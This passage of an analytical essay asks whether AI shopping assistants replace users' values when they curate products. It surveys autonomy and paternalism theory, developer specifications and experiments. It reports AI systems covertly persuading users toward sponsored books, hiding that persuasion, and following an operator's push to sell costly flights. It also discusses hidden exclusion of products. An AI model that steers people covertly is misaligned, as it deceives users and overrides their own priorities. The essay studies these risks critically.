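A related objection is that people rarely choose rationally anyway. Nys and Engelen argue that accidents of people's surroundings often lead them to choose poorly, so critics shouldn't assume that a person would have chosen autonomously without the influence. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so an influence can make a person less autonomous even if they weren't fully autonomous before. A critic also doesn't need to prove that the influence spoiled a particular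 choice, just as exposing people to asbestos puts them at undue risk whether or not a given person gets cancer.

But Graff's reply requires comparing the assistant with the shopper's actual alternative, which may be a hurried search that serves their priorities worse than a mildly biased assistant would.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Thaler and Sunstein also point out that people's preferences are often ill-formed. A developer can hardly replace a user's priorities if the user has no settled ones.

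Suppose a user who has never thought about where down comes from asks an AI assistant to help choose a jacket. The assistant's answer opens with a true account of how producers collect the feathers, and the user ends up weighing animal welfare alongside price and warmth and buys a synthetic jacket. If the answer had opened with prices, the same user would have weighed only price and warmth and bought down. Either purchase fits the priorities the user ends up with, and the developer overrides no earlier view about down because the user had none.

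The objection succeeds for this user, and premise 3 fails. But the objection doesn't help a developer whose assistant recommends a synthetic product to someone who has said that animals don't matter. Many shoppers also have a fixed budget or a strong dislike before they type anything.

A user with no opinion about jackets can still have values that bear on the choice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, distinguish shallow preferences from the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations. A vegetarian who has never considered down still has a commitment that bears on whether to buy it, and someone saving every pound for a house has one that bears on the price. A shortlist can go against such commitments even when the user had no preference between the jackets.

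For a user who really is undecided, the better question is how the assistant influenced the priorities they ended up with. The user can weigh a fact about feathers, look it up and dismiss it. If the assistant instead describes the synthetic jacket at greater length and in warmer language, the user has nothing to weigh and may not notice that it is doing so.

### Beliefs, values and purchases

Premise 5 depends on what it means to replace someone's values. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

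A user who never sees the down jacket may wrongly believe that the synthetic one is the best on offer and buy it, even though it doesn't fit their priorities. The developer's priorities have replaced the user's in the selection of jackets, but the user still cares about price and warmth as much as before.

An assistant literally replaces someone's values only if it gets them to judge by standards that aren't theirs. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who sees that a forest matters ecologically but, while talking to an AI assistant, comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs first. This is a deeper interference than selecting what a shopper sees, but the evidence that shopping assistants do it is much weaker. The claim that curation replaces the user's values is easier to defend when it is about how products are selected.

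Sharma and colleagues count deferring to an assistant as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. A user who says "just pick one" and gets the jacket they would have wanted isn't disempowered under this definition.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about whether a hidden exclusion would reduce the user's autonomy or merely leave them with a worse jacket.

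On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, which Graff discusses, a desire is autonomous if it responds to the person's higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The user who wants a cheap, warm jacket and is happy to want that passes this test, even if the assistant hid the best one. The usual criticism is that all of a person's desires, including the higher-order ones, might result from manipulation or oppression. For example, a wife raised to put her husband's wishes first may sincerely approve of doing so.

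Gerald Dworkin therefore required "procedural independence" as well, meaning that the desires must have formed in an acceptable way. This fits the undecided user, whose priorities formed during the conversation. It applies less to the missing down jacket, because the user's desires didn't change. One could extend the idea by asking whether the user would still accept the assistant's method of choosing after learning how it works. Someone who cares about animals might be pleased to learn of the extra weight, while someone on a tight budget might be furious.

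Joseph Raz describes the autonomous person as "(part) author of his own life", which he says requires an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. An adequate range doesn't have to include every option or even the best one, so a shopper who chooses between two jackets instead of three loses little autonomy. The loss would be more serious if every assistant excluded the same kind of product, or if the user already had few options, as someone with a severe food allergy might. Independence is harder to secure, because manipulation can subject one person's will to another's even when plenty of options remain.

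For Philip Pettit, freedom means not being under another's unchecked power. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A developer could change the weight on animal welfare in tomorrow's update without asking anyone, so users are subject to its power even if today's ranking is flawless. This account explains why an honest ranking might not be enough. It could also count too much as domination, since a supermarket can rearrange its shelves whenever it likes and few people feel dominated by it. Part of the difference is that supermarket customers can see the shelves and go elsewhere, while users who don't notice a change in the ranking have no reason to leave.

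Other accounts focus on the method of influence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same scholars, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. On this definition, an assistant that announces "I list higher-welfare jackets first" isn't manipulating anyone, but one that conceals the weight it gives to welfare might be, at least if people's inability to notice omissions counts as a weakness that it exploits.

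Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock object in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They think researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. So even proof that an assistant conceals a weight it uses to choose what shoppers see wouldn't settle whether its users are less autonomous.

Graff has a different complaint about manipulation, which is that standard accounts, including that of Susser and colleagues, require an intention, and it is often unclear who has one. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything, and disagree even more about whether an algorithm can. Each employee may honestly deny having intended or foreseen the result. Under these accounts, a bias toward wool that came from training would not count as manipulation.

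Graff proposes treating wrongful influence as a kind of negligence. On this view, an influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from using it, unless something outweighs this. The influencer's intentions don't matter, just as a housing company's intentions don't matter when a building it neglected collapses on its tenants.

Graff sets two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for reasons that really count in favour of what they do, and their decisions must fit their wider commitments and plans. The user who buys the synthetic jacket believing it is "the cheapest warm jacket" fails the first condition, because the claim is false. The second condition concerns patterns over time, so one jacket hardly affects it, but an assistant that steered most of someone's purchases for years could affect it a good deal.

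Graff writes about social media, where companies train their systems to maximise the time people spend and the ads they click, and where the systems can exploit individual weaknesses. An assistant answering a question about jackets doesn't necessarily do either, so a critic would have to show that it creates a comparable risk. Still, his account is the most useful for judging a developer, because the verdict is the same whether the bias came from a principle, a payment or an accident of training.

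### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

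Some of these cases literally fit the charge of replacing someone's values. Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and it labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" without helping users work out what they themselves valued. Some users later regretted sending the messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

The low overall rate is evidence against the claim that AI assistants routinely take over people's judgment. It is weaker evidence about shopping, because when an assistant excludes products without saying so, the conversation contains no sign of it. A rater would see a request for a warm jacket and a sensible answer recommending a synthetic one. Similarly, the AI judge in Li's headphone tests did not flag the slanted recommendations.

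Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, although the approval may also reflect a lasting desire to defer to the AI. Users' approval alone therefore doesn't show that a developer's shortlists follow their values, and training a model on such ratings could reward the wrong answers.

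### One leaning across many purchases

A shop assistant who dislikes down affects a few customers a day, and a colleague may have the opposite taste. An AI model can apply the same preference across millions of conversations. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that people who treat a model's answers as neutral information may unknowingly adopt values that came from its training and from corporate decisions. A few developers could then nudge the values of a whole population, which has no clear precedent.

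A small effect on each person can add up. At the rate Iannelli and Ai measured, a million answers naming a product would produce about 20,000 extra visits to it within a day. If a model's leaning decided which jacket it named, the maker of synthetic jackets would notice the difference in visits, even though nearly all users ignored the advice.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also warn of a feedback loop. Future models will learn from records of what people do, and earlier models will have influenced some of that behaviour. If assistants recommend synthetic jackets and people buy and review more of them, the next model may learn that people want synthetic jackets. Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't solve this, because real people would have written the reviews.

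Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that personalised systems, varied prompts, models from different cultures and people's distrust of algorithms could weaken the effect. They also acknowledge that the evidence on how often people rely on AI for consequential decisions is uneven. AI advice can also widen choice by showing people options they wouldn't have considered. In Rithum's survey, one in five shoppers had bought from an unfamiliar brand because AI recommended it.

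ChatGPT can influence shoppers in a uniform way even though its answers vary. It could name different brands every time and still choose only synthetic jackets.

A leaning in what an AI system shows shoppers matters more when more people use the system, but scale doesn't make it any more of a replacement for each person's values. If a default changes whenever a user objects, it doesn't override anyone who objects, however many people use it. It may still shift a market, because most people never object. A developer with a billion users therefore has more reason than a small shop to check whether its defaults match what those users want.

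### When the charge holds

Curation most clearly replaces a user's values when the user has stated a priority, gets a shortlist that goes against it and has no practical way of finding out. This happens when someone says that animals don't matter and asks for a cheap, warm jacket but is never shown down, or when an assistant drops the down jacket because wool jackets earn a commission. Experiments show that models can behave in these ways, but nobody yet knows how often public assistants do. To estimate that, researchers would need to test them with shoppers whose priorities they already know and products whose qualities they have established.

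Curation doesn't replace the user's values if the user's own priorities would have led to the same shortlist, or if the user knows about the developer's preference and can have it set aside on request. When users haven't mentioned animals, a default is a fair guess if it matches what most such users want. A default that matches only what the developer hopes they want mildly substitutes the developer's values for theirs until they object. "Replacement" is the wrong word when users form their priorities during the conversation, though they may still have a complaint about how the assistant influenced them.

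If an assistant says that it doesn't recommend down jackets, the developer's values limit what it offers, but a user who wants down knows to look somewhere else, which they might not if the exclusion were hidden.

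## Steering for the user's own good or for the sake of others

A developer may have a good reason to add its own priorities to a shortlist, such as saving the user from a mistake or protecting people or animals that the purchase affects. These two reasons need different defences, and developers have published documents relevant to both.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected,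 which might or might not include animals, such as the geese whose feathers fill a down jacket.

OpenAI handles conflicts by giving each rule and instruction a level of authority. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. The hard rules mostly forbid actions such as contributing to physical harm or breaking the law. The defaults are like the jacket default, which stops applying when the user objects, although some, including objectivity, change only in response to an explicit instruction.

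The same article explains why OpenAI doesn't want its models to act on their own view of what benefits humanity. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey on that basis, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the article's example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

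The current version also addresses steering for the user's own good. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement and risks paternalism. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't act as though the user has already made a decision that it only expects them to make later.

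OpenAI also promises never to use standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This promise doesn't cover a travel agency's instructions to its booking assistant, which isn't one of those products.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the version published in January 2026, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, and Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy when a lawful activity endangers only the user.

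Separate rules govern which products an assistant can offer. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to merchants' product feeds in 2025, it barred alcohol, nicotine, weapons and prescription-only medicines, among other things, although adults can lawfully buy many of these. Such a rule may protect the buyer, other people and the company's legal position. A shopper who asks for a bottle of wine will soon notice the exclusion, but one who asks for a present for their father-in-law probably won't.

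OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Experiments and records of use are needed to establish how the models actually behave.

### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined the values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in conversations with users. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each conversation, counting as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a reply.

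"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 distinct values that Claude expressed in conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism, in 22.9%, and transparency, in 17.4%. These are mostly standards for doing a job well and have little to do with what a user ought to want. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. In most of the rest, the user hadn't expressed any values. Strong resistance tended to occur when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

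These results give little support to the idea that Claude regularly pushes moral views on people. But Claude stated its values most openly when it resisted or reframed the user's values, and it usually left them implicit in ordinary supportive exchanges. A request for a warm jacket is an exchange of that kind, so the study suggests that Claude would be unlikely to mention concern for geese if it influenced the order of the jackets.

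The study covers models that Anthropic has since replaced, and Huang and colleagues note that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own conversations. They also looked at what replies expressed, but not which options the replies left out. Researchers have to give a model a purchasing task to find out whether its values affect a purchase.

### An AI travel agent and the bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models from five developers. Each model acted as a travel agent that could search for experiences, check the details and buy tickets. In 13 scenarios, a user enthusiastically asked for something to do in a particular place and didn't mention animals.

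In one scenario, the user wanted an "authentic Sevillano cultural spectacle". The model found seven options in Seville, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral. The researchers wrote the bullfight's description to match the request best, as they did for a harmful option in every scenario. They counted an option as harmful if it involved animal fighting, racing, rides, captive performances or close contact outside a sanctuary.

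Each scenario had four versions: the original, one with the price advantage reversed, one with the ratings advantage reversed and one with the list in reverse order. Each model went through all 52 versions three times, for a total of 156 observations. A model scored a point if it bought a harmless option or bought nothing. On average, 65% of the options were harmless, so a model that picked at random would score about 65%.

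No model beat that figure. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7%, and the other nine scored significantly lower. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did worst, at 19%.

The researchers then changed the company in the model's standing instructions from a neutral booking service to a certified ethical travel company. The new company favoured experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved and passed over those that weren't. The instructions didn't mention bullfights or any other specific activity. Every model's score rose, by 17 to 77 percentage points and 48 on average.

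| Model | Neutral company | Ethical company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |

Scores also depended heavily on the activity. With the neutral company, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time.

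To explain the differences, Brazilek and colleagues measured how much of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare, using web searches, news articles and Wikipedia. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure roughly doubled the odds that a model would avoid the activity. The models may therefore have learned which attractions are controversial without learning a general concern for animals. That conclusion is tentative because the researchers tested only 13 activities and couldn't inspect the training data.

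### Moral failure or fidelity to the request

One can read these results as a moral failure. Nobody had asked for a bullfight by name, and a flamenco show is also an authentic cultural spectacle. The models' scores when the prompt described an ethical company suggest that they could often tell which options harmed animals, but without that prompt they usually booked the harmful one.

On the other reading, the models did what the user asked. The researchers made a harmful option the best match every time, so a model that ignored animal welfare and always bought the best match would score zero. A score of 19% is far below random choice, but it could come from a model that mostly follows requests and occasionally avoids harm. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't separate disregard for animals from attention to the request. They plan to test what human travel agents would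 book, which would be a better comparison than random choice.

The 65% line is misleading for the best model too. In four of the 13 scenarios, almost every model booked the harmful option. A model that always fails those four can score at most 9/13, or 69%, so Claude Opus 4.8 got close to 65% by avoiding harm in most of the other nine, not by choosing at random. Anthropic's general approach can't fully explain this result, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored no higher than 40%.

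The rise under the ethical company can also be read both ways. The models might have a concern for animals that they don't normally act on, or they might only be following instructions. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models went along with an operator that wanted to sell expensive flights, and an ethical operator may benefit from the same obedience. This serves customers who chose the travel company for its ethics, but those who don't know about its stance get recommendations that give weight to animal welfare without having asked for them.

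It is hard to tell what tourists really want. Brazilek and colleagues cite research in which tourists said in surveys that they cared about animals but still chose attractions that treat animals badly. The survey may show what they value and the booking may be a lapse, or they may have given the survey a respectable answer and shown what they value by booking. An agent that skips a bullfight for the tourist's sake has to be right that the tourist would regret going, but it doesn't need to know this if it is acting for the bull's sake.

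### Mill's objection to deciding for other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Mill was writing about law and social pressure, which are harsher than an AI system's shortlist of products, but his reasons also apply to gentler interference.

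One reason is that people usually know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. This argument is weaker when the outsider is an AI system, which may have data on how long a jacket will last and a record of the user returning the previous two jackets. The system still has to learn from the user how much an extra year of wear is worth to them.

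The other reason, which applies no matter who knows more, is that relying on an AI system's choices could weaken a person's own judgement. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes Mill's claim that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. A person who lets an AI system make every significant choice for ten years might get a good result each time but gradually lose the ability to evaluate options without it. The essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on later exams without it.

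That study tested mathematics, which students are meant to learn. Few people want to become good at comparing jackets, and someone who lets an assistant do it may spend the time on decisions that matter more to them. The worry about lost judgement is stronger when the assistant makes value judgements, such as how much extra to pay for better treatment of animals.

Mill made an exception for ignorance. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there's no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The exception depends on the lack of time, and an assistant writing to a user almost always has time to give a warning.

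Ordinary people seem to share some of this intuition. In experiments for *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), the economist Max Grossmann let participants intervene in another person's choice. Participants intervened less than half as often when the chooser was fully informed, and many preferred to have the chooser make an informed decision. But when they did impose an option, they relied on their own preferences about as much as on the chooser's. Developers may likewise sincerely believe they are correcting users' mistakes while partly imposing their own tastes.

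### Controlling evidence to improve beliefs

Epistemic paternalism means controlling the evidence a person gets, without their agreement, in order to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended some forms of it in 1991, using the rules of evidence in court as an example. A judge may keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors would probably give them too much weight and may reach a more accurate verdict without them.

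Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) develops the argument that people are overconfident about their own judgement, so they rarely adopt restrictions that would help them, and others sometimes have to impose them. The book sets two main conditions. There must be strong evidence that the people affected will end up with better beliefs, and the restrictions mustn't conflict with other important reasons, such as moral ones.

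An assistant could use this argument to justify leaving out a frightening but unrepresentative story about a jacket's zip breaking on a mountain. If 2% of the zips break, stating that figure without the story may give the user a more accurate idea of the risk. A user who asked for a reliable summary would probably approve, in which case this is ordinary editing, not paternalism.

Most assistants lack the safeguards of a court, where the rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can challenge a judge's ruling, and the judge has no stake in the verdict. Users can't see the rules an assistant applies, and nobody in the conversation argues for the evidence it left out. Its developer may also earn money from the sale, so withholding bad news about a product "to avoid alarming people" could easily fail Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions.

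### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about AI that steers people for their own good. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", which use some information about a person to recommend what they should choose. A choice engine might rank three cars as Good, Better and Best for a particular buyer and still let the buyer see the other cars.

Sunstein wants choice engines to correct two problems, missing information and predictable errors of judgement. One such error is present bias, or giving too little weight to the future. He cites a study of car buyers who valued a dollar of future fuel savings at only 16 to 39 cents. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but will save $2,000 in fuel, after allowing for the delay. A buyer with this bias values the saving at $320 to $780, picks the cheaper car and ends up $1,200 worse off. A choice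 engine could put the efficient car first and explain why.

He also argues that AI can treat people differently when a single message for everyone would backfire. For instance, graphic warnings on sugary drinks affect people without self-control problems more than people with them, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. A choice engine could show the warnings only to the people they would help.

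Sunstein says choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees. A mild one recommends an option, and a moderate one also puts obstacles in the way of the alternatives, such as extra clicks or an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids the alternatives or makes them very hard to choose. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) insists on a high degree of freedom of choice and warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people's biases.

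Sunstein recalls in a later article that the standard he developed with Richard Thaler is to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". This rules out steering buyers toward efficient cars simply because the developer prefers them. But it doesn't specify when the chooser should judge. A buyer may prefer the cheap car today, regret it in three years and forget the regret when the next cheap car comes along. The recommendation can also change what the buyer cares about, so the buyer's later approval isn't independent evidence that the recommendation was right.

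### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Sunstein himself points out that some people who pass up fuel savings may care more about safety, looks or performance, in which case they aren't making a mistake. Cosmos Institute asks who decides whether a choice is a bias or a preference. If the choice engine decides, it partly constructs the person's "real" wishes. This may be hard for the person to notice, because becoming more rational can feel the same as becoming more like the engine's idea of a rational person.

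Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that personalised steering makes most sense if somebody other than the user controls the AI system. A health agency might put a gruesome warning on a bottle of soda, but hardly anyone would hire an assistant to show them a warning they dislike.

That is too hasty, because people do pay others to be strict with them. Someone trying to save money might tell an assistant to hide every jacket over $150. This would limit their options for their own good, but it isn't paternalism because they asked for it. Koralus's question still matters for any restriction the user didn't request.

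He also objects that personalisation, which Sunstein sees as an advantage, makes steering harder to hold to account. People who all see the same warning label can compare notes and campaign against it, but shoppers who are each steered differently by an assistant have no shared experience to complain about.

Koralus also worries that assistants could limit what people and markets learn by trying things. If assistants filter choices through one model of what is good for people, fewer people will try the options it rules out and discover that it was wrong. Shoppers might never try a new kind of insulation, for example, because the assistant's model of a good jacket came from older materials. He would prefer AI systems that ask questions and help people to think, as Socrates did. That would exercise the judgement Mill cared about, although Li's headphone experiment showed that a question can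 also steer someone towards a product.

### The jackets and the user's own good

Suppose the down jacket costs $120 and lasts four winters, while the wool one costs $240 and lasts twelve. Over twelve winters, the user would spend $360 on down jackets or $240 on a single wool one.

Suppose a user asks for a jacket that isn't too expensive. An assistant could list down jackets first and mention the cost per winter, list wool jackets first because they are cheaper in the long run, or show only wool jackets to prevent a false economy. If the user hadn't thought about durability, all three might lead to the same purchase.

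But the user may have only $150 this month, may be moving to a warm country in the spring, or may enjoy having a new jacket every few years. Ranking wool first doesn't help any of these people, and hiding the down options is worse. Mentioning the cost per winter helps people who hadn't thought about it and takes the others a few seconds to read. If a user knows both figures and still buys down, the assistant has no mistake to correct.

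The case would be different if the user had said in an earlier conversation that feathers give them a rash. Leaving out the down jacket would then follow the user's own wishes, provided the assistant correctly remembered what causes the rash and who gets it.

### Why concern for others isn't paternalism

A third-party reason for steering a purchase is one that concerns people or animals other than the buyer. An assistant that lists a synthetic jacket ahead of a down one for the sake of geese doesn't claim to know the buyer's interests better than the buyer does, and it could admit that down would suit the buyer better. The objections to paternalism therefore don't apply, and "it's my life" isn't a sufficient reply, because the purchase also affects others.

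Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, and he supported laws against cruelty to animals. But he didn't think every harm justifies interference. Someone who wins a job in a fair competition harms the losing candidates, and society rightly doesn't interfere. A developer who shows that a purchase causes harm must still show that the harm is serious enough to act on and that a shopping assistant is the right place to act.

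The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate. An assistant might recommend an electric car because it will save the buyer money and because it will reduce pollution. If the claim about savings is false, the developer can't defend it by pointing to the reduced pollution, because it told the buyer that the car was in their own interest.

### Who may decide a contested moral question

An assistant could use existing estimates of some harms. Sunstein suggests that choice engines might count the damage from greenhouse gases, and supposes for simplicity that a ton of carbon causes $100 of damage. If one car emits ten tons more than another over its life, the engine would add $1,000 to the first car's cost. That car would then rank below the cleaner one even if the cleaner one cost $700 more.

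But the buyer pays the extra $700 and never asked for the damage to be counted. Sunstein notes that economists usually prefer to address pollution with taxes or similar incentives, and cites an estimate that fuel economy standards are at least six to fourteen times less cost-effective than a fuel tax. A tax also addresses the question of authority, because elected legislators set it. An assistant that compares costs honestly will then count the harm by including the tax, without having to make a moral judgment.

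There is no widely accepted figure for how much animal welfare should count. In the jacket example, the developer gave it a weight of 0.5, and another developer could just as sincerely choose zero or five. Even the facts that go into the score involve judgement. Brazilek and colleagues classified the attractions themselves and acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about camel trekking and horse-drawn carriages. They also point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to non-human welfare, which gives developers a public reason to study the problem but doesn't settle what weight to use.

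OpenAI's answer is to set firm limits on serious harm and leave most other moral questions to the people using its models. The obvious objection is that the goose isn't in the conversation. Leaving the decision to the buyer gives the last word to someone who benefits from a cheap, warm jacket, and an assistant that never considers geese will help to sell a great deal of down. (A ranking that ignores animals isn't neutral either, although it can still follow the user's priorities.)

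This objection shows that a developer may reasonably care about geese, but not that it may act on this concern without telling the user. Other developers could make the same argument about alcohol, contraception or goods from a country they consider an enemy, sincerely believing that they were preventing harm. Anyone who approves of hidden steering for the sake of geese should ask whether they would accept it from a developer whose moral views they reject.

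A developer can also decline to take part in something it considers wrong, as a shop can refuse to stock fur. If the developer is open about the refusal, it doesn't mislead anyone.

### Telling, reranking and excluding

An assistant that takes the welfare of geese into account can raise the concern with the user, rank a down jacket lower or leave it out. Raising the concern gives the user a reason they can weigh. For example, the assistant might list the down jacket first and add that the manufacturer doesn't say how it collected the feathers. Users who care about this can then choose a synthetic jacket, while others still get the jacket that suits them best.

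Reranking has a stronger effect because people may follow the order without thinking about it. Sunstein describes a way to keep it open, which is to show the ranking with and without the effects on others. With the developer's weight of 0.5, the two lists would look like this:

| Rank | Price and warmth only | With animal welfare added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down (8.5) | Synthetic (11) |
| 2 | Synthetic (6.5) | Down (9.5) |
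| 3 | Wool (5.5) | Wool (8) |

The user can see that the developer's concern changed the top result and can use either list. The developer still influences the choice by deciding which list to show first, but it no longer hides the alternative.

Hiding the down jacket without telling shoppers would protect the most geese. Suppose 100 shoppers would buy down if nobody mentioned animals, and 30 of them would switch to synthetic if they knew how producers collect the feathers. If everyone reads the assistant's note explaining this, it prevents 30 purchases of down, while hiding the jacket might prevent all 100. The extra protection for geese comes entirely from overriding the 70 shoppers who would still buy down if the assistant were honest with them.

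A defender of exclusion could accept this and reply that the suffering of geese outweighs the loss of a slightly better jacket. If the harm is grave enough, that is a good argument against helping with the purchase. An open refusal would end the developer's part in it, although some of the 70 would then buy down jackets elsewhere. To defend hiding the refusal, the developer would also have to claim a right to mislead those people over a product they can legally buy.

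Telling users about a product's effects has problems too. Every jacket affects factory workers, the climate and much else, and a list of every effect would be unreadable. The assistant also has to be even-handed. Synthetic fabrics shed plastic fibres, so mentioning the geese but not the plastic would steer the user without saying anything false. Too much moral comment can become the kind of lecture that OpenAI forbids in the tobacco example, though one relevant sentence about a product is different from asking the buyer to justify wanting it.

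Informing the user is harder when an agent does the shopping, because it is too late to tell them about the geese once the agent has bought the jacket. The agent could ask the user once, in advance, whether there are products they want to avoid. It could also check before buying something many people find objectionable. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's updated Spec, the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

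Brazilek and colleagues set up both of their travel companies so that the agents would book without asking follow-up questions. The agents therefore had to choose for the tourist. A human travel agent could have said that the closest match was a bullfight and asked whether the tourist would prefer the flamenco.

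## What disclosure does and does not achieve

A developer that openly declines to recommend down jackets misleads nobody. But disclosure helps shoppers only if they notice it and can use it. A company can also disclose some things and not others: that someone paid to have an item shown, how the ranking works, which moral commitments shaped the answer, or what the answer left out.

| What the company discloses | What a jacket shopper would learn | What exists in 2026 |
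|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | The maker of the wool jacket paid | Labels on ads in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews |
| Ranking | Price and warmth count equally | General lists of factors, without their weights |
| Moral commitments | Better animal welfare adds points | Public documents about a model's overall conduct |
| Omissions | The assistant considered down and dropped it | Almost nothing |

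Sponsorship labels are the most developed form of disclosure. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei) compared the major assistants in May 2026 and found that those with ads label them and mostly keep them separate from the answer. Copilot also adds a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Companies disclose less about how they rank products. Perplexity, an AI search company, says that an algorithm orders its product listings and that advertisers can't buy a place among related products, but it doesn't describe the other influences on ranking.

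OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution disclose moral commitments, but a shopper would have to read a long document and then guess whether any of it affected which jackets they saw. OpenAI's API also reveals pages that the answer didn't cite, but ordinary users don't see them.

### Persuasion with and without a label

The best evidence on sponsorship labels comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. A fifth of the books they saw were sponsored. The researchers assigned sponsorships at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

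Some participants used an ordinary search page that put unlabelled sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. In the mildest version, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these warned participants that the assistant would promote some products and labelled each of those "Sponsored". Another told the model to hide what it was doing.

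| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

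Random choice would have produced about 20% in the first column. Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap could be chance. The instruction to persuade accounted for most of the difference with all five models.

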